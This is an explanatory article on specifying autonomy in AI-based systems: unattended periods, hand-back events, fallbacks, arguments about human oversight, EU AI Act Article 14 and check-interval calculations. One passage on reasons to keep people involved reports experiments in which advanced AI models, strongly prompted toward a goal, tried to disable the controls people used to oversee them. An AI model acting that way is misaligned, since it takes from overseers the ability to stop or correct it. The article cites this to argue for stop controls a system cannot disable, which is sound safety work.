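# Autonomy in AI-based systems: how long they may run unsupervised and when control must return to people

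## What autonomy means and what has to be specified

Autonomy in an AI-based system is its ability to work for a prolonged period without human oversight and control. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has a good deal of autonomy, as does a robot that moves shelves around a warehouse overnight. A software agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps) also has a good deal of autonomy when its owner leaves it to repair code unattended. People still decide where these systems may work and have to take over when the systems meet a situation they cannot handle.

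*Certified Tester AI Testing (CT-AI) Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Henschelchen and colleagues, 2021) states that a fully autonomous system would be completely independent of human oversight and control, and that in practice people do not often want one. The syllabus was written for the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), whose syllabuses underpin a widely used family of certificates for software testers. Short of that extreme, autonomy is a matter of degree, and BSI (2024), the British standards body, defines it in its aviation vocabulary as a scale for the level of human oversight and control.

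The syllabus's definition implies that whoever specifies an autonomous system must know how long it should perform satisfactorily without human intervention and identify the events that require it to return control to its human controllers.

The requirement about time includes the word "satisfactorily" because a system can keep running after it has stopped working well. A sorting robot whose camera gathers dust will go on moving parcels long after it has begun to drop them in the wrong bins, so its battery life doesn't show how long it can be left alone. The specification therefore needs an unattended period, which is the longest time the system may run before a person must check it, whether or not it has asked for help. It also needs hand-back events. A hand-back is the return of control, or of a single decision, from the system to a person, and a hand-back event is a condition, named in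 advance, on which the system must start one. The condition might be heavy rain for a car or a payment above a certain sum for a software agent.

A specification has to set both how long the system may run unsupervised and which events must return control to a person. If a dusty camera makes a robot misplace parcels, its software registers nothing unusual and has no event to report, so only a person who comes to check will find the mistake. A car at motorway speed has to detect trouble itself, because no schedule of checks is frequent enough to catch a load falling off the lorry ahead.

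### A stricter definition of autonomy

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, defines autonomy much more narrowly. A system is autonomous only if it can change "its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. A robotaxi cannot leave its city or switch to parcel delivery on its own, so by this definition it is not autonomous, however many hours it drives alone. It is automated, which means that it functions without human intervention "under specified conditions". The standard calls the opposite of autonomy heteronomy, which covers any system that operates under the constraint of outside intervention, control or oversight. It classes even an "AI agent" as an automated entity.

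The testers define autonomy by how long people stay away, while ISO/IEC defines it by who sets the goal. A haul truck that worked a mine for a month without help would be highly autonomous under the testers' definition but only automated under ISO/IEC's. The testers' definition is probably more useful to someone who has to approve a machine, because ISO/IEC's would put almost everything on sale in the same category. But ISO/IEC's stricter definition does point to a real danger. A specification describes one task in one set of conditions. If the system can widen either by itself, as a software agent might if it had permission to install its own tools, the specification no longer describes the system that is running.

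*autonomous systems*, a comparison of definitions by the German research institute bidt, quotes another definition from the new EU machinery rules, under which mobile machinery has an autonomous mode if all its essential safety functions work in its working area "without permanent interaction of an operator". The institute objects that a machine would then stop being autonomous as soon as a safety function failed, when it would be more natural to say that it had stopped being safe. The objection seems right, and it is a reason to specify separately how independent a system is and how safe it is while independent.

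### Why cars have levels of driving automation

SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes J3016, the best-known scale for self-driving cars. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is the international edition. According to its foreword, it differs from J3016 only in number, name and small editorial points. ISO has since marked the international edition for revision.

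The scale uses the term "driving automation", which fits because it measures how much of the driving the equipment performs on a sustained basis and how much remains for a person. "Autonomous" would fit badly at both ends of the scale, because a person supervises constantly at the lower levels, and at the top level the car does all the driving but still goes where its passenger sends it. This is why Dussa-Zieger and colleagues point out that the official label for the cars people call autonomous is "full driving automation". Crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking do not determine a car's level, since a car at any level may have them.

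| Level | Name | What the system does | Who must be ready to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | No sustained driving | The driver, who does everything |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | The driver, at every moment |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | The driver, at every moment, with eyes on the road |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | All the driving, in set conditions | A "fallback-ready user", who may look away but must take over on request |
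| 4 | High driving automation | All the driving, in set conditions | Nobody, while those conditions hold or while the car brings itself to a stop |
| 5 | Full driving automation | All the driving, wherever a person could drive | Nobody |

The most important step for a specification is the one between levels 3 and 4. The copy of the standard distributed by DIN, the German standards body, illustrates it with two sequences. At level 3, when something fails or the car leaves the conditions it can handle, the user takes over. If the user does not, the car falls back on a cruder measure, such as stopping in its lane. At level 4, the car reaches what the standard calls a minimal risk condition without a person's help, even after a complete power failure.

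The levels do not specify how long a system may run unsupervised. A shuttle that circles a campus for ten minutes and a truck that drives through the night can both be level 4. A buyer who asks for "level 4" has specified who must be ready to act, but still has to specify how long the vehicle may run without anyone checking on it.

### What the 2026 syllabus left out

The testers' own syllabus no longer covers duration either. Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues (2026) rewrote the *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus*, and version 2.0, which ISTQB released on 17 April 2026, no longer includes autonomy in its list of quality characteristics of AI-based systems, its glossary or its index. It still describes an intelligent agent as "an autonomous program" but doesn't define "autonomous". Teaching time for the chapter on quality characteristics fell from 105 minutes to 45. The release notes attribute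 this to consolidation, and ISTQB's announcement mentions alignment with standards such as ISO/IEC 25059, but neither gives a reason for dropping autonomy in particular.

ISO/IEC 25059, *Quality model for AI systems* (2023), lists properties by which to judge an AI system. It has no clause on autonomy. The nearest equivalents are two properties that concern a person's ability to intervene.

User controllability means that a human, or another external agent, can intervene in the system's functioning in a timely manner. The standard places it under interaction with the product, a category formerly called usability. For example, a passenger relies on user controllability when tapping a screen to make a robotaxi pull over.

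Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or hazard, and the standard puts it under security. arc42's *Intervenability*, an entry in an online catalogue of software qualities, quotes the standard as requiring that the operator can observe the system's state and that the system can move from an unsafe state to a safe one. A stop button alone may provide neither. If a robot arm is holding an engine block over a workbench, cutting the power could be the worst thing to do, and an operator in another building cannot know that without a view of the arm. A further technical specification, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is for engineers who build such control points and safe transitions.

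User controllability and intervenability both describe what happens once a person has decided to act. Suppose a bottling line stops within half a second of an operator's command, but the control room is empty from six on Friday evening until six on Monday morning. The line does very well on both properties, yet a fault that triggers no alarm on Friday night can spoil bottles for most of sixty hours, because a fault lasts until somebody notices it and their action takes effect. The new syllabus's sample criteria limit how long it takes to gain control, but not how long a system may go unchecked. One could read "in a timely manner" broadly enough to include the noticing, and the demand for an observable state gives that reading some support.

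The 2021 section on autonomy covered a period and a list of events, and the newer syllabus usefully adds how fast a person must be able to take over once called. A complete specification needs to answer the questions in both syllabuses. It is unwise to wait for the standard to supply them, because the second edition of ISO/IEC's *Quality models for AI systems* is still a draft, and the European version, CEN's *Quality models for AI systems*, is listed for publication in July 2027.

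### Three meanings of "unattended"

An unattended period of eight hours is ambiguous without a definition of "unattended". The word may mean that the system works without human action, though a person may be following every move. It may mean that nobody is watching, so a person will learn of trouble only from an alarm or at the next check. Or it may mean that nobody can be reached, so help won't arrive in time even if an alarm sounds.

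The 2021 syllabus uses more than one of these meanings. Its main text refers to independence from human "oversight and control", which implies that nobody acts and nobody watches. Its glossary, which follows an ISO/IEC technical report on testing AI, requires only that the system work for sustained periods without human intervention. A car that drives itself for long periods while the driver watches the road would meet the glossary definition but not the one in the main text. The instruction to identify hand-back events makes sense only if someone can be reached to take control.

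A household thermostat is about the simplest case. It runs for months without anyone adjusting or watching it, so by the testers' definition it has a fair degree of autonomy, though little or no intelligence. This is harmless while the family is at home, because they would soon notice if the rooms were cold. If they go abroad for two weeks in January and the heating fails, a basic thermostat cannot alert anyone, and the pipes may freeze before they return. The device is the same in both cases, so a limit on how long it may run unattended has to reflect whether anyone could find out about a failure and respond.

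Motorway driving shows how the three meanings of "unattended" differ. In a level 2 car, the driver may not need to touch the wheel for several minutes but has to watch throughout, so the car is unattended only in the sense that nobody acts. In a level 3 car, the driver can read a magazine, so nobody acts or watches, and safety depends on the driver being reachable within seconds. If he falls asleep, nobody can be reached, and level 3 provides for this only with a crude stop. A level 4 car has to cope with a sleeping passenger in normal operation.

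A robot alone in a locked hall at night may not be unattended in every sense. A guard at another site could be watching it on camera, or a technician could be on call. By telephone, the technician can approve a detour around a blocked aisle within a minute. To lift a fallen box off the robot, she has to drive to the site and unlock the door, which might take forty minutes. The lock protects people from the moving robot but also delays help when it is stuck. A specification should therefore state what the remote person can do, as well as that there is one.

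### Operating envelope, hand-back and fallback

Every case so far has assumed that the system works alone only under certain conditions, which make up its operating envelope. For vehicles the standard term is operational design domain, which can cover road type, weather, speed and time of day. For the robot in the hall, the envelope might be a dry floor, a maximum load and no people inside the door. For a software agent, it consists largely of permissions that set which files it may change, which accounts it may use and how much it may spend. ISO/IEC's phrase "under specified conditions" expresses the same idea and puts the burden on whoever specifies them. An envelope is useful only if the system, or something that monitors it, can detect when the system is about to leave the envelope.

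When that happens or another named event occurs, the system starts a hand-back. It may hand over full control, as when a driver takes the wheel, or just one decision, as when an agent asks whether to delete a folder and then carries on. A person must be available to receive the hand-back, with the information and authority to act within a stated time.

If nobody responds, the system needs a fallback, which is what it does by itself to reduce risk. A car can pull over or stop where it is. A warehouse robot can set down its load and park. A software agent can stop, save its work and undo a half-finished change. The standard for cars also uses "fallback" for the user's response, which invites confusion in a contract. It is clearer to call the person's part a "hand-back" and keep "fallback" for what the system does when no person takes part. A late response wastes time and money if the system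 can always stop safely and wait, but it can kill people if the system can't, as with a car in the fast lane.

### A blank specification

The robot in the hall shows how these parts fit together. It carries shelves between two marked zones (its task) on a dry floor with nobody inside (its envelope). A person checks it at least every eight hours. If an aisle stays blocked for two minutes, the robot calls the technician on duty. If the technician doesn't answer within ten minutes, it parks beside the wall and switches off its motors. These figures are invented, and the hard part is justifying real ones. Someone would have to show why checks can be eight hours apart rather than two, and would need test results to prove that the robot does call when an aisle is blocked.

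The one-page form below leaves the figures open and applies equally well to robots, cars and software agents. A system is not ready to run alone until someone can fill in every field.

| Field | What the entry has to settle | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the system does, and which decisions stay with people | |
| Operating envelope | The conditions in which it may work alone, and how it detects that it is about to leave them | |
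| Unattended period | The longest time before a person must check it, and whether "unattended" means that nobody acts, nobody watches or nobody can be reached | |
| Hand-back events | The conditions on which it must return control or a decision to a person | |
| Receiver | Who takes over, what that person can see, and what they can do from where they are | |
| Time allowed | How long the receiver has, from the call until they are in control or have decided | |
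| Fallback | What the system does by itself if nobody responds, and how long it can safely stay in that state | |
| Evidence | The tests and operating records that support each entry above, and the date of the next review | |

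## Deciding how far a system should run without people

The first field of the form covers what the system does and which decisions stay with people, so nobody can complete it before deciding how much independence the system should have. The reasons for and against keeping a person involved vary in strength from one function to the next, so a single level of independence for the whole system will usually be wrong for some part of it. For example, a hospital might let a delivery robot choose its own route but not let it unlock the drug drawer.

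### Two papers against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts software agents into five levels by how much the language model controls what the program does. At the first level, the program prints what the model produces. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program, and at the third it chooses which tool to use and what input to give it. At the fourth, a multi-step agent also decides what to do next and when to stop, but it can use only the functions that its developers wrote. At the fifth, the model writes and runs new code, and the system alone is in control.

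To see what changes at each level of autonomy, the team collected statements about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news. They grouped the benefits and harms under fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level. Risks to privacy, safety and security grow as people give up control. Usefulness and efficiency can grow too, if the system is accurate. The team concluded that risk to people rises with autonomy, that full autonomy has no clear benefit, and that systems that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

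The paper sorts claims carefully, but the team did not measure accident rates at each level of autonomy. The paper gives good reason to think that risk rises with autonomy, but much weaker reason for choosing a particular level at which to stop. Its definition of the top level is also inconsistent. In the text, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", while the table of levels mentions only creating and running new code. Agents that write and run code inside a sealed test environment, which are now routine, are fully autonomous by the table but not by the text. The text's definition is better because the constraints are what protect people.

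Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reach the same conclusion from a different definition. They borrow a three-level scale from 1990. At the first level a system achieves objectives that people set, at the second it adapts to changes in its surroundings, and at the third it develops its own objectives. They define full autonomy as the third level without responsible human oversight. They give twelve arguments against it and answer six objections. They also reject letting the ban lapse after some years, because some of their arguments don't depend on the state of the technology.

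Their evidence is uneven. They cite an OECD count of AI incidents reported in the press, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then climbed past 600 after February 2023. But AI use and press interest in AI also rose sharply after ChatGPT launched a few months earlier, so the count is weak evidence of whether autonomy caused the incidents.

A robot that moves shelves does not write its own code or set its own goals, so it is not fully autonomous by either paper's definition. It would be fully autonomous by the testers' definition if nobody ever checked it or could call it back. The argument for keeping people involved therefore has to apply to ordinary machines too.

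### Reasons to keep people involved

A specification covers only the situations that its writers thought of. People can sometimes cope with the rest by drawing on knowledge from outside the task. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) defends the variability of human performance as an asset. Specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) tend to treat this variability as a fault to remove, but the paper argues that few of their usual solutions would work without it. Mitchell and colleagues describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way to North America and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems, which they could do because they had a separate source of information and enough time to consult it.

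Goals can also change while a system is working. Suppose an events company tells a software agent to order 400 chairs overnight, and that evening the organisers move the event to a hall that holds 150. The agent may follow its instructions perfectly and still order too many chairs. If the order is easy to cancel, a check in the morning is enough. Otherwise, someone who knows about the move has to confirm the order before the agent places it.

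Errors can build up unseen in a long task because the agent treats the result of each step as correct when it starts the next. An agent that merges two customer lists may read 3 April as 4 March near the start, then carry out every later step correctly on the wrong dates. If each of fifty steps has a 99 per cent chance of being right, and no step corrects an earlier one, the chance that all fifty are right is only about 60 per cent. A check halfway through limits how much work depends on a mistake, though it doesn't make the agent more accurate. Mitchell and colleagues add that tracing such a chain of errors afterwards can be slow and stressful, which uses up some of the time the agent saved.

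Accountability requires somebody who can explain a decision and answer for it. The more steps a system takes by itself, the harder it becomes to trace who that is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises this concern, citing earlier scholarship. If an agent empties a bank account through payments that no person approved, the owner, the developer and the supplier of the language model can each blame one of the others. Requiring a person to approve payments above a certain sum establishes who decided. It does not ensure a good decision, and it is unfair to the approver if they could not check the payment.

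Finally, people want to be able to stop or correct a system because they may have misjudged it. This reason holds even for a system that outperforms people on average, because that average was measured under past conditions. Adewumi and colleagues cite experiments by Meinke and others in which advanced AI models, when strongly prompted to pursue a goal, tried to disable the controls people used to oversee them. A stop control therefore has to be one the system can't disable. It doesn't require constant supervision, so a buyer can insist on one even for a machine that otherwise runs alone for days.

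### Reasons to leave people out

Some writers want full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues report hopes that it would help researchers understand human intelligence and that strong AI would offset human error and irrationality. Adewumi and colleagues cite Liu and others, who advocated fully autonomous AI in 2023, and Riesen, who made a moral case in 2022 for autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. They object that Riesen doesn't say whose laws the weapons would obey or how anyone would verify their reliability.

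They are less convincing on the objection that people slow everything down. They reply that removing people would make those people redundant and leave them feeling they had lost their worth. That may be true, but it is an argument about dignity and doesn't dispute that the work would go faster. It also doesn't address the case of an overseer who makes the work no safer, which is a more awkward problem for anyone writing a specification.

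The classic account of that problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about factories and flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are mostly watching the equipment and taking over when it fails, and people do both badly.

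Bainbridge, summarizing vigilance experiments going back to Mackworth in 1950, reported that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm must watch for rare faults, but that leaves the problem of who will notice when the alarm itself breaks. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

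Operators do not monitor equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, so a good safety record weakens the human check against the next failure. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it. Operators also cannot check each decision as it happens if the computer applies fully specified rules faster than a person can and takes more factors into account. They can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable. If the owner installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is unclear why that judgement should override the computer's.

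Taking over is hard because skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can bring a chemical process to a new level smoothly, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. After a long spell of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice, and will have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in a quarter or half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator answering an alarm has no time for that, and a driver may have only seconds when a car hands back control.

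Bainbridge suggested that operators control the system by hand for a short period in every shift, or train on a simulator where that is impractical. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which seldom need help, may require the most spending on training. A buyer who keeps a person in reserve has to budget for this training, or that person will be no use when needed.

Her half-hour limit comes from tasks in which almost nothing happens. Someone who approves a software agent's requests reads and answers messages throughout the day, so the limit may not apply to them. The danger for them is that oversight becomes nominal. A clerk who must approve 600 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each. If the screen shows only the recommendation, and the manager demands an explanation only when the clerk rejects one, the clerk will approve nearly everything, which leaves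 the organisation with very little control even though it has someone to blame.

Some hazards develop too quickly for a person to respond. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. People can shut a process down by hand if the shutdown can safely wait several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure does its damage within a few seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs. She wrote that nobody should build the process if no such response is possible and the consequences would be unacceptable.

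In other places a person could help but can't communicate with the system in time. A radio signal takes between about three and twenty-two minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, so a rover at the edge of a slope can't wait for advice from Earth. Radio also travels very poorly through seawater, so many underwater robots are out of contact until they surface. People still control such machines, but they do so beforehand, by choosing the route, the limits and the conditions for abandoning the task.

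### Whether an overseer improves the results

A person may catch the system's errors, but may also overrule it when it is right. Let *e* be the share of decisions that the system gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the overseer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the overseer wrongly overturns. The share of wrong decisions that remains is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

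Oversight reduces the number of errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the overseer catches, and *f* is the share of correct decisions the overseer wrongly overturns. In an invented example, an overseer catches 60 per cent of errors and wrongly overturns 1 per cent of correct decisions. If the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the overseer reduces the error rate to about 3 per cent. If the system is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, the same overseer raises the error rate to about 1.4 per cent, because there are few errors to catch and many correct decisions to overturn. If tiredness or misplaced trust cuts the catch rate to 20 per cent, the weaker system's error rate falls only from 5 per cent to 4.95.

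The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. An overseer who slightly raises a system's error rate may still be worth having if the errors they catch would kill someone and the errors they add cause a ten-minute delay. The calculation should therefore weight each term by the harm involved and include the overseer's wages.

The historical evidence fits both possibilities. Bainbridge describes a study that Ephrath published in 1980, in which a system performed worse when the operator had a computer's help. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload. The study shows that checking can do harm, but Bainbridge gives no figures for how much. In the 1980 missile alarm, the human check worked, but this is a single incident, and Mitchell and colleagues chose it because the check worked. Neither case is a sound basis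 for predicting how a pharmacist or a warehouse supervisor would perform today.

A buyer can find out more by measuring *c* and *f* directly. To do this, the buyer gives the intended overseers a set of past decisions, some of them wrong, with the same screens and time per decision as they would have at work. A trial is better than planting errors in the live system, where they could cause harm and would teach people to distrust sound equipment. The trial should last as long as a normal shift, because a twenty-minute test would miss the decline in attention.

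### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, this decision is partly legal. The AI Act imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as the biometric identification of people at a distance. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, covered by laws listed in Annex I. *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

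Providers can build the oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. The measures must be in proportion to the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
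- remain aware of automation bias, which is the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it has produced
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The requirements are stricter for remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately. EU or national lawmakers can lift this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

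Article 14 sets no maximum unattended period. It also doesn't clearly require continuous monitoring, and its reference to proportionality probably allows periodic checks where the risk is low. Oversight is meant to deal particularly with risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements, which include risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider therefore can't excuse an unreliable product by having a person oversee it.

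Automation bias is the weak point. The law requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it, but someone who knows that attention fades after half an hour can still miss a fault in the second hour. Training slides on the bias are easy to produce, but they don't measure how many errors the overseer catches. A trial that measures *c* and *f* would be much better evidence that a person can oversee the system "effectively".

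These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. It generally covers systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

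The Omnibus also moved the EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers robots, to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act's high-risk rules, including Article 14, do not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a commentary on an unofficial website, describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped. That is a fair description of the plan, but the wording for machines will depend on what the Commission adopts. Meanwhile, anyone buying a robot can use the list in Article 14 as a guide to what the new rules will probably contain.

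### A decision procedure

The arguments on both sides become easier to apply when the buyer takes one function at a time and answers five questions about it:

1. How severe is the worst error that could plausibly happen?
2. Can anyone reverse it, and at what cost?
3. Who would notice it, and how soon?
4. How quickly does it do harm?
5. Would the person who would really be on duty do better, with the information and time they would have?

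If harm would occur before a person could respond, the system has to act by itself, and its makers have to prove beforehand that it does so reliably. If they can't, the buyer should slow the system down, keep people away from it or do without the function.

When there is time for a person to step in, a function can run alone if its errors are minor, easy to reverse and easy to notice. If errors are severe or permanent, a person should make the decision, provided they would do better than the system. If they would do worse, their approval adds nothing, and the money is better spent on ways to detect errors sooner and undo them. If the remaining risk is too high, the buyer should leave the function out. Buyers should be cautious about errors that are hard to notice, even when each one is small, because they accumulate until somebody looks.

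For example, a robot might carry medicines and supplies around a hospital at night. Nurses open its locked drug drawer with a badge, and a pharmacist is on duty in the building.

| Question | Choosing a route | Braking for a person | Opening the drug drawer when a badge fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | A late delivery | A fall, perhaps a broken hip | A patient misses a dose, or someone steals an opioid |
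| Reversible? | Yes | No | No, once the drug has gone |
| Noticed? | Yes, from arrival times | Yes, at once | Perhaps not until the next stock count |
| Speed of harm | Minutes | About a second | Minutes |
| Would a person do better? | No | No, too slow | Yes, if the pharmacist checks |
| Decision | The robot, alone | The robot, alone, after proof | The pharmacist |

The robot can choose its route without asking anyone. A dispatcher in the basement wouldn't know which corridor was clear, and a poor choice delays a delivery by a few minutes. Somebody should still check the arrival times regularly, in case the robot has started taking a long detour every night. This answer depends on what the robot carries. If the hospital wants to send urgent blood samples by robot, a late delivery becomes a severe error and the function needs to be reassessed.

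The robot should also brake without waiting for a person, but for a different reason. At 1.2 metres a second, it would travel almost two metres while a remote operator took a second and a half to react to a patient stepping out of a doorway. An operator who had watched an empty corridor since midnight would probably take longer. The hospital should therefore ask for braking test results before it lets the robot near patients, and should not accept a promise that somebody will watch the camera. After a collision there is plenty of time, so a person should decide when the robot may move again.

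When a nurse's badge fails, a pharmacist should decide whether to open the medicine drawer, because they can telephone the ward, ask who is there and look up the prescription, none of which the robot can do. A wrong decision may stay hidden for days, and waiting a few minutes for the pharmacist is usually acceptable. For the rare patient who cannot wait, the ward needs a separate emergency supply.

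This works if the pharmacist gets three calls a night. If poor badge readers push that to eighty, she will start approving requests without phoning, and the hospital would do better to repair the readers than to remind her to be careful. If the hospital later abolishes the night post and sends the calls to a security guard who can't see prescriptions, the answer to the fifth question changes, and the drawer should stay shut until morning.

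## Setting the longest acceptable unattended period

The longest acceptable unattended period needs to be a number that someone can justify. A buyer can set it by balancing the cost of checks against the cost of faults, by working back from how quickly a fault causes damage, or by measuring how long the system performs well without human attention. These methods use different evidence, and if they give different periods, the buyer should normally choose the shortest.

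### What a check can prevent

A robot arm might sort parcels in a depot while a supervisor checks on it every few hours. If a dusty camera makes it misplace parcels, checking twice as often roughly halves the number misplaced. More frequent checks would not protect a worker whom the arm hits, because the injury happens in under a second.

Checking more often reduces harm only from faults that persist or grow between checks. A failure that causes harm immediately needs automatic protection, such as a light curtain that cuts power to a robot arm when someone breaks a beam across the entrance to its work area.

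Checks can still help prevent sudden accidents indirectly. A light curtain may fail unnoticed and stay broken until someone tests it, and the arm's brakes may wear thin for weeks before they slip. Both conditions last long enough for a person to find them, so they belong in the calculation even though the accident itself does not.

### Balancing the cost of checks against the cost of faults

Let *c* be the cost of one check, *r* the number of unnoticed faults that arise per hour, and *L* the loss per hour from each fault until someone finds it. If the checks are *T* hours apart, they cost *c*/*T* per hour. A fault is equally likely to arise at any moment between two checks, so on average it lasts for half the interval and costs *LT*/2. The total hourly cost is:

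*c*/*T* + *rLT*/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*T*² + *rL*/2, equals zero, which gives:

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rL*))

In the depot, suppose a check takes the supervisor 20 minutes and costs £15. Unnoticed faults arise 0.02 times per hour, or once every 50 hours, and each costs £60 an hour because staff must find and re-sort parcels. The best interval is √(30/1.2), which is 5 hours. These invented figures illustrate how the cost changes on either side of the best interval.

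| Hours between checks | Checks, £ per hour | Faults, £ per hour | Total, £ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.00 | 1.50 | 7.50 |
| 3.5 | 4.29 | 2.10 | 6.39 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 8 | 1.88 | 4.80 | 6.68 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 6.00 | 7.50 |

The total changes little near the minimum, so an interval twice or half as long as the best one raises it by only 25 per cent. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the inputs. A buyer who underestimates the fault rate by a factor of four gets an interval twice as long as it should be. This helps because the fault rate is usually the least certain of the three inputs and can take a long time to prove by testing.

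Changing the interval between checks, *T*, does not reduce the cost of sudden accidents. If such accidents happen *s* times an hour and each costs *H*, they add *sH* to the hourly cost in the same equation, and that term does not depend on *T*.

The cost of a check should include more than wages. According to NASA's guidance on maintaining its facilities, unnecessary maintenance can increase the chance of failure. A supervisor who opens the arm's housing every hour may eventually leave a cable loose, and *c* should include the expected cost of that mistake. For software agents, the cost also includes the interruption. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for an agent deciding whether to consult a person, with delay and the drain on attention on one side and the risk of irreversible errors on the other.

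The formula also treats harm as building up evenly, but some faults do more harm per hour the longer they last. If a fault's total cost grew with the square of its duration and reached the same £300 after five hours, the best interval would fall from 5 hours to about 4.5. That change is small, but it would be much larger if the harm started slowly and then jumped, as when a leak reaches an electrical cabinet.

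### Hidden failures in protective devices

Safety engineers set the interval for testing a light curtain by limiting the probability that the device will be out of order when someone needs it. Few people would want to set the interval by putting a price on a crushed hand. IEC 61508, the international standard on the safety of electrical and electronic control systems, links the probability that the device will be out of order to the proof-test interval, the time between tests designed to reveal hidden failures.

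*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, simplifies the standard's formula for the average probability of failure on demand to *λT*/2, where *λ* is the rate of dangerous failures and *T* is the proof-test interval. The formula divides by 2 for the same reason as the cost calculation: a device that fails at a random moment stays out of order, on average, for half the time between tests.

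An engineer can rearrange the formula to find the test interval. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) does this for a pressure-relief system whose sensor, controller and valve together had 4.1 dangerous undetected failures per million hours. To keep the probability of failure on demand at 0.005, staff would have to test the system every 2,439 hours, or between three and four times a year.

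This works only if the device is rarely needed. HSE limits the simplified formula to devices needed no more than once a year, and advises that demands should be much rarer than proof tests. Otherwise a real emergency is likely to reveal the failure before a test does. Lundteigen and colleagues show that applying the formula to a device with 20 demands a year and a stricter safety target would require 359 tests a year, which would be impractical and would wear out the equipment.

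The obstacle sensor on a hospital robot may have to act a hundred times a night. If it fails, the robot will encounter another patient in the corridor long before a technician finds the fault. The robot therefore needs to test the sensor continuously and stop when it fails. Lundteigen and colleagues note that failures a device detects in itself add relatively little risk, provided that staff restore the device promptly or the device puts the equipment into a safe state in time.

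Frequent tests are also of limited use if they examine only part of the device. In HSE's example, a valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year and a full test every four years has an average probability of failure on demand of 0.032. Moving the valve part of the way every three months reveals some of the faults and cuts the figure to 0.015. Doing this every hour would only cut it to about 0.014, because the partial test can't reveal the other faults. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* points out that the usual calculations assume a test that reveals every undetected dangerous failure. Similarly, a supervisor who glances at the parcel arm through a camera every ten minutes will see a jam but not a worn brake.

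### Working back from the first sign of a fault

Reliability-centred maintenance takes into account how quickly a fault becomes serious, which the cost calculation that gave 5 hours for the depot left out. Nowlan and Heap set out this approach at United Airlines in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*. They aimed to give every scheduled maintenance task an explicit reason.

Its central quantity for timing inspections is the P-F interval, the time from the point at which an inspector could first detect a fault (P) to the point at which the equipment fails (F). If the checks are further apart than this interval, a fault can appear and cause a failure between two of them. Reliabilityweb, a trade site for maintenance engineers, gives half the P-F interval as the usual time between checks. A more general rule is to divide the interval by the number of chances the buyer wants of catching the fault.

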